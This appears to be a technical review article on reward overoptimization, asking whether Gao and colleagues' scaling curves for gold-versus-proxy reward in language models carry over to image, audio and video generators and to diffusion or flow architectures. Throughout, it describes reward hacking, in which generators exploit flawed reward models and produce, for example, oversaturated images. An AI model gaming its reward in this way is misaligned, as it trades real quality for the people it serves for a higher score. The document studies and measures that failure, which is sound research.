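# Do reward overoptimization curves hold across media and generator architectures?

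## Rewards, optimization and the main kinds of generator

Reward overoptimization is the decline in quality that occurs when a generative model keeps training to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. The score and the quality rise together at first, but eventually the quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in language models this rise and fall follows simple formulas based on how far the model has moved from its starting point. The same formulas may not hold for models that make images, audio or video, since many of those models work quite differently.

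In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, to score higher on HPSv2.1, an automatic measure built to predict which pictures people prefer. The score rose from 0.289 to 0.298. But when trained annotators rated pictures for 500 prompts, the share with an overall rating of "excellent" fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. Ratings for realism and aesthetics also fell. These shares are small, and the training method was a baseline for the team's own method to beat, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact figures.

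Image generators trained this way fail in a recognizable manner. HPSv2.1 is known to favour oversaturated colour, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of models trained on it alone as "oily". *DeRaDiff* (2026) grades the failure as mild, moderate and severe in three versions of another image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, trained with successively weaker penalties for departing from the original model. It reports drastic shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour.

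HPSv2.1 is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers usually train such a network on comparisons in which people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, adjusting the network until the winners tend to get the higher number. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds, so an output one point ahead is predicted to win about 73% of the time. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained their reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare outputs without knowing which models produced them. Other rewards are cruder. A pure aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) describes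 stopping training at the seventh epoch because the pictures can stop matching their prompts past a certain score.

The proxy reward is the score that training tries to increase, and the gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. Ideally the gold reward comes from human raters, as in the FLUX case, but human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and trained smaller proxies on its labels. Many image researchers use a looser substitute, a held-out metric, which is a quality score not used in training. This is risky because automatic scores can miss the same flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had visible defects and one that didn't. HPS, the family of scores that includes HPSv2.1, rated the clean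 picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. A widely used aesthetic score did worse than chance.

Strictly, overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The peak is the distance from the starting model at which the gold reward is highest. Ban and colleagues saw this shape when they trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer relative of the model above, on a preference score alone. The score kept climbing while quality levelled off and then dropped. AI models judged the quality, so this is evidence from a held-out metric. The general principle is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

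Terminology varies. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, use "overoptimization" for images, as Gao and colleagues do for text. Other image researchers use "reward hacking", which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse. The terms mostly overlap, though "hacking" emphasizes the trick that earns the score and "overoptimization" emphasizes how far the training has gone.

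### Measuring how far a generator has moved

A generator is a probability distribution over outputs. Before optimization it is the reference model, and optimization shifts probability toward outputs with a high proxy reward. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the optimized generator and q for the reference model,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose a toy generator can make only three kinds of picture, and training on a colour-loving reward shifts it toward the vivid ones:

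| Picture | Reference q | Optimized p | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.220 |
| Natural | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Vivid | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.585 |

The KL divergence is 0.585 nats. Nearly all of it comes from the vivid row, where the optimized generator often does something that the reference model rarely did. If the reference model had never made vivid pictures, the divergence would be infinite. Swapping p and q gives 0.498, and this asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, although Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners call it one anyway.

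KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If the same shift stops halfway, at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the KL divergence is only 0.167 nats, so the second half of the shift adds about two and a half times as much KL as the first. The square root is 0.41 at the halfway point and 0.76 at the end, which is much closer to equal steps. As shifts get smaller, doubling the shift comes closer to multiplying KL by exactly four and its square root by exactly two. Gao and colleagues therefore define d as the square root of KL and write their formulas for gold reward in terms of d, with one formula for each of the two optimization methods they tested.

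No one can sum over every possible essay or photograph, so in practice researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. For language models, Lambert describes drawing texts from the optimized model, subtracting each text's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the optimized one, and averaging the differences. This takes little compute as long as both models can give the probability of a finished output.

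### Three ways to apply pressure

Best-of-n sampling does not train the generator. It draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. The search stays close to the reference model because that model could have produced every selected output on its own. The method works on any generator that can produce samples. For language models, a short formula gives the KL divergence from n. Gao and colleagues report about 6 nats for 1,000 draws and about 10 nats for 60,000, so selection moves the distribution slowly as n grows.

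Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) changes the generator's weights. The generator produces some outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats from the updated generator, which can drift far from the reference model. In GRPO, a common version, the generator produces a group of outputs for each prompt, and each score is measured relative to the group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The update uses only the score, so the reward can come from a human vote or a yes/no check as well as from a network.

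Many RL setups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the generator close to the reference model. It is unclear how much this penalty matters for images. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes after training Stable Diffusion v1.5 without the penalty on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit". Xue and colleagues, who trained on more than 10,000 prompts, saw little difference without the penalty and dropped it by default. The two experiments used different reward models and RL algorithms, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

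Reward-gradient training gets more information from each score. A learned reward model is usually a differentiable network, so calculus can give, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the score. Training passes this gradient back through the generator and into its weights. ReFL, the method behind the FLUX case above, works this way and is fast. Shen and colleagues saw noticeable changes in FLUX's pictures within 30 training steps, against more than 100 for GRPO. But a picture can take dozens of steps to generate, and sending a gradient back through all of them uses a lot of memory and can make the gradient explode. ReFL and a similar method, DRaFT, therefore train only the late part of the process. The method can't be applied directly to text generated word by word, because choosing a word is a jump between separate options and an ordinary gradient can't pass through a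 jump. The available workarounds are approximations.

### How generators produce an output

An autoregressive generator builds its output one token at a time. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampler picks one. The probability of the finished output is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. This calculation is exact and takes almost no extra computation. Lambert's method for computing KL depends on it, as does most of what is known about overoptimization in language models.

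A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. In the version that Fan and colleagues train, the network takes the current noisy picture and computes the mean of a Gaussian, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner picture from that Gaussian, and the loop repeats until no noise is left. The probability density of each step is easy to compute. The density of the finished picture is harder, because it is an integral over all the sequences of noisy pictures that could have led to it, and Fan and colleagues point out that this integral has no known closed form.

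Policy-gradient RL avoids the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, with the reward given only after the last one, so it needs only the densities of the steps. There is no equally simple way to compute the KL divergence between distributions of finished pictures. The common substitute is to sum the divergence over the steps, which gives an upper bound.

Flow-matching models such as FLUX are closely related to diffusion models. In the rectified-flow version, training blends a picture x with noise ε along a straight line, (1 − t)x + tε, and the network learns to predict the velocity along that line, ε − x. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so each starting point leads to exactly one picture. Xue and colleagues treat diffusion and rectified flow as two forms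 of the same method, because one update rule covers both once the variables are rescaled.

Because the flow's steps are deterministic, Xue and colleagues inject fresh noise at each one to create the varied attempts and step probabilities that policy-gradient RL needs. Determinism also gives the output an exact density, at least in principle. This density depends on the known density of the starting noise and on how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes neighbouring points along the way. The same is true of a diffusion model run through a deterministic sampler. For a large picture, computing the density means following the flow in very fine steps and usually estimating the spreading term by random sampling, so it isn't automatically available with each picture, as the probability of a string of tokens is.

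Masked diffusion language models apply the denoising idea to text. Generation starts with a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, the sampler fills in some of them, and the network predicts the rest again given the new tokens. If the blanks are filled one at a time in random order, a ten-token sentence can be generated in 3,628,800 different orders, and its exact probability is the average of its probabilities under each order. Researchers normally use a bound or a sampled estimate instead, whereas an ordinary language model can calculate the exact probability of a sentence with little computation.

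### Medium and architecture

A generator's medium is the kind of output it makes, such as text, images, audio or video, and its architecture is how it makes that output. A medium doesn't require a particular architecture, though people often conflate the two because language models are mostly autoregressive and the best-known image models mostly denoise. *AR-GRPO: Training Autoregressive Image Generation Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies RL to image generators that work token by token. Meta's MusicGen makes music from audio tokens in a similar way, and masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks.

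Comparing a language model's curve with that of FLUX changes both the medium and the architecture, and usually the reward model, so any of these could explain a difference between the curves. A comparison is more informative when one of these factors is held fixed. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, on HPS, and its pictures became unrealistic and over-saturated, much like those of denoising models trained on the same family of scores. This hints that some failures come from the reward, though similar-looking pictures don't establish that the curves have the same shape.

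The first question is whether gold reward follows the same curve in d when generators with the same architecture make images, audio or video instead of text. The second is whether it follows the same curve when generators for the same medium work by repeated denoising instead of token by token.

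## The curves measured in language models

Fitting a curve takes many accurate measurements of gold reward at different distances from the reference model, and collecting that many from human raters would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, as the gold model.

In most of the experiments, the reference model was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people. It wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the winner, however small the margin. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10% as a test set and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.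 The team excluded two even smaller proxies because they did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

The team then optimized the reference model against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with RL. The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. The team used a KL penalty only in one experiment about the penalty itself. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimization. Afterwards the team shifted all scores so that the reference model's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means the average answer has improved by half a standard deviation.

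### Two formulas and their peaks

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for RL,

where log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and they have different values for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply gold reward climbs at the start and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence after n draws is log n − (n − 1)/n.

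For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper's appendix labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that expression gives the peak's position.) The curve is a symmetric parabola, so gold reward returns to the reference model's level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak.

For RL the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at the peak, d = exp(α/β − 1). The peak height is β·exp(α/β − 1), or β times the peak distance. Gold reward then falls more slowly than it rose, returning to the reference level at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance and 7.4 times the peak KL.

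To illustrate the difference, this example uses invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for RL.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | 0.64 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws per prompt. RL peaks at d = exp(1.4) ≈ 4.06, or 16.4 nats. The two peaks are almost equally high, but RL reaches its peak at about four times the KL. Best-of-n also becomes impractical at a much lower KL than RL, since reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million draws per prompt, and 64 nats would take more than 10²⁸.

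The RL peak is also much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak, because it depends on them exponentially. If β is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak in this example moves from 4 nats to 6.25, while the RL peak moves from 16.4 nats to 54.6. A small error in a fitted RL coefficient can therefore cause a large error in estimating when to stop training, even if the formula is right.

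### How well the formulas predicted

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on the curves they had measured. A formula chosen this way will usually fit those same curves, so data collected afterwards is a better test. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The extension covered only a short range of d, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

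The evidence for the RL formula is weaker. The team fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the functional form.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 draws was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The proxy score never fell. A smooth curve appears only when hundreds of such jumps are averaged, so an experiment with few prompts may not show one.

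### What changes the coefficients

Larger proxies did better when the generator and the 90,000 comparisons were held fixed. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to larger proxies handling unfamiliar outputs better. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly, and both trends were roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters. For RL, one value of α fit every proxy size, and only β had to vary. Under the RL formula, a lower β with the same α gives a later and higher peak. These trends let researchers estimate how much gold reward a proxy of a given size will yield before they optimize against it.

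More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β didn't change with it in any clean pattern. There was a rough threshold at 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one pass, but one pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later found that the height of the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

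The team also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. Their results weakly supported this. The rule would be useful if it held, because held-out loss can be measured easily, without an optimization run.

Generator size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though two sizes are thin evidence for a general rule.

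Surprisingly, runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at any given KL, which widened the gap between the two rewards without raising the gold reward. The team warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings.

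### Where the formulas fall short

The formulas are for gold reward, and the team couldn't find a satisfactory one for proxy reward. Proxy reward seemed to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, but the best-of-n scores curve slightly, so a straight line fitted them poorly. The gold formulas gave values that were too low when extrapolated to larger distances. A reliable formula would be useful in practice because developers can always see the proxy reward, and could more easily notice when a run was behaving abnormally.

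The RL formula must also be wrong near d = 0. Its slope, α − β − β log d, becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which would mean that quality improves infinitely fast as the model first moves away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the starting slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), where γ is a third fitted constant, and the best fits had small values of γ.

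With γ = 1, that power law is exactly the best-of-n formula. When γ is close to zero, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the power law approximates the RL formula with different constants. The results for the two methods can therefore be read as one family of curves with a different exponent for each optimizer. The experiment doesn't explain why best-of-n should give an exponent of one and PPO an exponent near zero.

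KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing optimizers. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and for the same loss after the peak. KL grows roughly as log n in best-of-n, and roughly as the square of the number of steps in RL without a KL penalty. Changes to a model that are unrelated to the reward also add KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour a lot and add very little KL.

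When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, without KL, best-of-n and RL looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between the two rewards, then reached a higher peak in gold reward. The two formulas may therefore differ partly because the methods use KL differently and, to a lesser extent, because they exploit the proxy differently.

The authors treat their use of a synthetic gold reward as the main limitation. Human labellers can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and a fixed gold model doesn't capture that kind of failure. The authors also worried that reward models resemble one another, which could make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

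Gao and colleagues asked for tests in other environments and with other optimizers, and wrote that confirming the results elsewhere would be "extremely valuable". They had already seen similar-looking curves on WebGPT, but WebGPT is also a language model that writes text, answering questions with the help of web searches.

### Direct preference methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests the RL formula on methods that have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the generator on a fixed set of comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model, so the generator's probabilities act as an implicit reward. The paper also tests two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which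 use different loss functions on the same comparisons.

The task was summarizing Reddit posts, with about 92,000 comparisons for training. The generators were Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size and method, the team trained a model at each of seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the generator close to the reference model. They evaluated the 63 finished models and also checkpoints from partway through training. They measured quality by win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the generator's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of a gold reward.

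With all three methods, win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of the training data, so the decline doesn't require seeing the same examples twice. IPO was the least prone to this decline. The team saw the same pattern in another model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the quadratic is a weak comparison because it uses KL instead of its square root, d. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted a quadratic in d, the form that describes best-of-n, the error was about the same as for the RL formula. The experiment therefore supports using the square root of KL, but it doesn't distinguish the RL formula from a quadratic in d.

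There are two likely reasons for this. Close to its peak, any smooth curve looks like a parabola, so the two formulas differ clearly only far from the peak. The measurements were also noisy. With 256 prompts per evaluation, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which can easily hide the difference between two similar curves. A win rate must also lie between 0 and 100%, but both formulas eventually fall without limit, so neither can be right at very large distances.

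Generator size had a strong effect here, unlike in the earlier experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model moved to much higher KL under the same constraint and started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In a direct method the generator is also the implicit reward model, so making it larger improves both. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are more robust, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs.

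### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments in language models mostly confirm that optimization can go too far, but they are less consistent about when gold reward falls, or whether it falls at all within the range tested.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reproduced a severe fall in gold reward with open models. They used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter Pythia model against proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. In the first round of training, gold reward dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative.

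They mainly studied what happens when developers collect new comparisons on the improved model's outputs, train a new proxy and optimize again. Gao and colleagues had used their RL formula to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is d(α − β log d + β log k). Using k rounds instead of one therefore adds βd log k. Returns diminish, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

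Wolf and colleagues did find diminishing returns. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. But the results match the formula only loosely, because the best variant broke its assumptions. That variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds, which made each new proxy better than the last, and it restarted from the original reference model each time, so distances didn't accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the previous round's model is closer to what the formula describes, but generators trained that way overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. The formula assumes rounds short enough to end before overoptimization sets in, and these rounds ran past that point.

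Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that gold reward leveled off instead of falling. They trained generators of 1 to 2 billion parameters using RL with a KL penalty, and used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. Proxy reward rose throughout the 600 training steps, while gold reward in one typical run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the generator and the proxy, but gold reward was never more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

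This is roughly what one would expect if a KL penalty works like early stopping. The penalty holds the generator near the top of the curve, and the proxy reward can keep rising at the same distance. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, with some evidence. In an exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. Even the larger fall is small. A run with no penalty would have tested the RL formula more directly.

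Their best-of-n results agree with the earlier finding on data. At n = 64, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. This share hardly depended on which of three language model families the generator came from.

*APLOT* (2025) reports no peak in a best-of-n test of the reward model it introduces. A 27-billion-parameter gold model scored the selected answers, and the gold score rose steadily from 0 to 5 nats, but 5 nats corresponds to only about 400 draws. The parabola in the original formula also rises steadily until its peak, so a good enough proxy would produce the same result under that formula. The test shows that the peak can lie beyond the range people normally use, which is good news for users of that reward model, but it does not test the formula.

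Other results suggest that KL doesn't always predict where quality peaks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training Pythia models with a bonus for varied output in place of a penalty for leaving the reference model. The KL of the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely at similar KL values. KL alone therefore can't have determined where quality fell, even with the same medium, architecture and optimizer. There was no simple trend with size either, since the middle-sized model did worst.

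Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a different kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and names the better one, either directly or after writing out some reasoning. They trained generators of four sizes on these choices, using a version of DPO that samples new outputs during training. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story rankings from Reddit votes.

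When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before answering, the largest generator overoptimized soonest. The 8-billion model peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion model at about step 320, while the two smallest peaked at around step 460, near the end of the run. This looks like the effect that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. The comparison isn't exact, because they located the peak by KL while these peaks are in training steps, and a larger model might move further in KL with each step. The pattern also depended on the judge. With a judge of the same size that answered directly, the 8-billion model kept improving until about step 450.

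The same experiments cast doubt on held-out accuracy as a guide to robustness. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly. Yet the generators trained with direct-answer judges reached a higher gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and on average they lost less between the peak and the end of training. Reasoning isn't necessarily the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge answered directly, which may have favoured the direct-answer judges. Still, the suggestion that equally accurate proxies are equally robust doesn't seem to extend to reward models that work in different ways.

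Raychev and colleagues also found that gold ratings rose as regularization weakened, all the way to the weakest setting they tested. This may only mean that those runs were still on the rising side of the curve. Only smoothed KL values survive from the experiments, and the authors say they can't use them to establish how gold rating depends on KL.

### One medium, one architecture, two curves

Gao and colleagues' original comparison of best-of-n with RL is still the most useful one for judging whether the curves hold across media and architectures. They used the same generator, prompts, proxies and gold model for both. Changing only the optimizer changed the formula, with the term that lowers gold reward going from βd² for best-of-n to βd log d for RL. Both curves were measured on text generated one token at a time.

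If an image generator's curve differed from a language model's, the difference would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of images or denoising unless the same optimizer had produced both curves. Best-of-n and policy-gradient RL can produce both. Reward-gradient training is common for image generators, but none of these language-model curves used it.

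## What would count as the same curve in another medium

If an image generator's quality rises and then falls under optimization, as the language models' quality does, that alone doesn't show that the formulas of Gao and colleagues describe it. "The same curve" could mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that gold reward has a peak. Testing it takes three measurements, one on the reference model, one near the best point and one well past it. Gold reward must fall by more than the measurement error while proxy reward is still rising. The experiment doesn't need KL, because training steps or the number of draws can put the measurements in order. But many formulas have a peak, so finding one is little evidence for any particular formula.

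To show that the same formula fits, an experiment needs a KL estimate and gold scores at many distances, including some far from the peak. Plausible rival formulas should also fit worse. The RL formula and a parabola in d may fit noisy win rates equally well, as the direct preference experiments showed. The optimizer also has to match the one for which the formula was fitted.

Another claim is that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy and the amount of preference data. Testing this requires a family of proxies trained on labels from one gold source. In language models, Gao and colleagues found clean trends for proxy size but not for data. Aouad and colleagues found a data trend, but it describes only the height of the peak. It also implies slow progress, since the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons rises by only about 40% across their ten proxies,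 which were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

The most useful of the four claims is that a fit at low KL predicts the fall at high KL, because a developer could then stop a run before the fall begins. To test this properly, researchers must choose the formula before they see the high-KL data, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n. A formula could pass this test for one proxy even if its coefficients followed no trend across proxies, so the four claims aren't strictly ordered from weakest to strongest.

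None of the claims requires α and β to have the same values in text and music. The values depend on the units of the gold score, and essay quality and song quality have no common unit.

### Rescaling by the peak

Dividing each curve by its own peak removes the units. Let x be the distance divided by the peak distance, x = d/d_peak, and divide gold reward by its peak height. For best-of-n, d_peak = α/2β, so

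R = x(α/2β)(α − αx/2) = (α²/4β) · x(2 − x).

The factor in front is the peak height, which leaves x(2 − x). For RL, d_peak = exp(α/β − 1), so log d = ln x + α/β − 1. Substituting this gives

R = βd_peak · x(1 − ln x),

where βd_peak is again the peak height. Neither rescaled formula has any free parameters.

| x = d/d_peak | Best-of-n: x(2 − x) | RL: x(1 − ln x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
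| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| e ≈ 2.72 | −1.95 | 0 |

A zero in the table means that gold reward has returned to its starting value. If the curves for songs and essays follow the same formula, they should therefore coincide after rescaling.

The table also shows roughly how much data a test needs. Suppose raters compare an optimized generator's pictures with the reference model's, and the win rate peaks at 70%, which is 20 points above an even split. At x = 1.5, the best-of-n formula gives 65% and the RL formula about 68%. For that gap to be twice the standard error, the experiment needs roughly 1,100 comparisons at that distance. At x = 2, the gap is 12 points, and about 60 comparisons would be enough. Measurements far past the peak are therefore much more useful for distinguishing the two formulas than extra measurements near it.

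The power law d(α − βd^γ) approximates the RL formula when γ is near 0 and matches the best-of-n formula at γ = 1. Rescaled in the same way, it becomes x(1 + γ − x^γ)/γ, which returns to its starting value at x = (1 + γ)^(1/γ), or 2.25 when γ = 0.5. An experiment in a new medium could estimate γ and its uncertainty, rather than choose between the two formulas, and compare the estimate with the value for text under the same optimizer.

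Rescaling depends on locating the peak, which is hard because the top of the curve is flat. At a distance 10% away from the peak, gold reward is still within about 1% of its maximum, so the highest measured point may be some way from the true peak. An error in the peak's position stretches or shrinks the whole horizontal axis. Fitting the formula to all the points and calculating the peak from the fit is safer. If gold reward never declines over the range tested, the peak's position is mostly a guess and the rescaled curve has little value.

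### What measurement errors do to the curve

For denoising generators, KL is usually summed over the denoising steps. This sum, called the path KL, is only an upper bound on the output KL, which is the divergence between finished outputs.

Overestimating KL by a constant factor is harmless here. If measured KL is always four times the true value, every measured distance is twice the true one. In the best-of-n formula, α halves and β falls to a quarter of its value. In the RL formula, β halves and α becomes (α + β ln 2)/2. Both formulas keep their form, and the peak height and the rescaled curve don't change.

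An overestimate of KL that drifts during training is a bigger problem. Suppose the overestimation factor grows in proportion to d. If x is the true distance divided by the peak distance, it then appears as x^1.5. A gold reward that truly follows the parabola x(2 − x) would appear to be 0.86, 0.90 and 0.65 at measured distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 times the peak distance, where the RL formula gives 0.85, 0.89 and 0.61. With ordinary noise the two would be indistinguishable, and a researcher would report the wrong formula with an excellent fit. Best-of-n avoids this error because its KL is calculated from n. In an RL curve, the error would move the return to the starting value from 2.7 to about 4.5 times the peak distance.

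Using win rate as the vertical axis can also distort the curve, because a win rate can't exceed 100% and large gains are compressed near that limit. Suppose true gold reward follows the best-of-n parabola and the win rate follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a peak gain of 3 points. The win rate is 95% at the peak and 90% at half the peak distance. Measured from 50%, the halfway gain is 89% of the peak gain instead of 75%, so the curve looks too flat near its peak. With a peak gain of 1 point, the figure is 78% and the distortion hardly matters.

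If the win rate depends only on average gold reward and always rises with it, squeezing that reward into a bounded win rate can't move the peak or the point where quality returns to its starting level. When the gold score is bounded, those two positions are therefore better evidence of whether two curves match than the shape between them.

Learned scores can have a similar problem. *CAST* (2026) compares two automatic measures on 307,772 pictures from four strong image generators. The average PickScore, which predicts human preference, ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907 across the generators, while the average on GenEval 2, which checks whether each requested detail is present, ranged from 0.734 to 0.829. A narrow range can still be usable if the noise is equally small, but a score near its ceiling can make a clear peak look like a plateau.

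### Human raters as the gold reward

Even human raters, the ideal source of gold reward, often disagree. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of pictures, and any two of them agreed 83.8% of the time when neither chose a tie. For video, raters comparing trained generators in *IsoVRBench* (2026) agreed only 59.4% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People in the same study scored between 84% and 100% on pairs that differed in one controlled way. Comparing outputs from two points on an overoptimization curve is more like comparing trained generators, since the pictures or clips can differ in many small ways at once.

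Random disagreement mostly increases the number of comparisons an experiment needs. If a fixed share of votes were coin flips, every win rate would move toward 50% by the same proportion and the rescaled curve would stay the same. But halving the visible gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same relative precision. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), annotators judged 600 pairs of videos and preferred the optimized model in 29% and the original in 17%, with ties in the rest. The 95% interval for that 12-point difference runs from 5 to 19 points. This is good evidence of an improvement, but intervals that wide couldn't establish which formula a curve follows.

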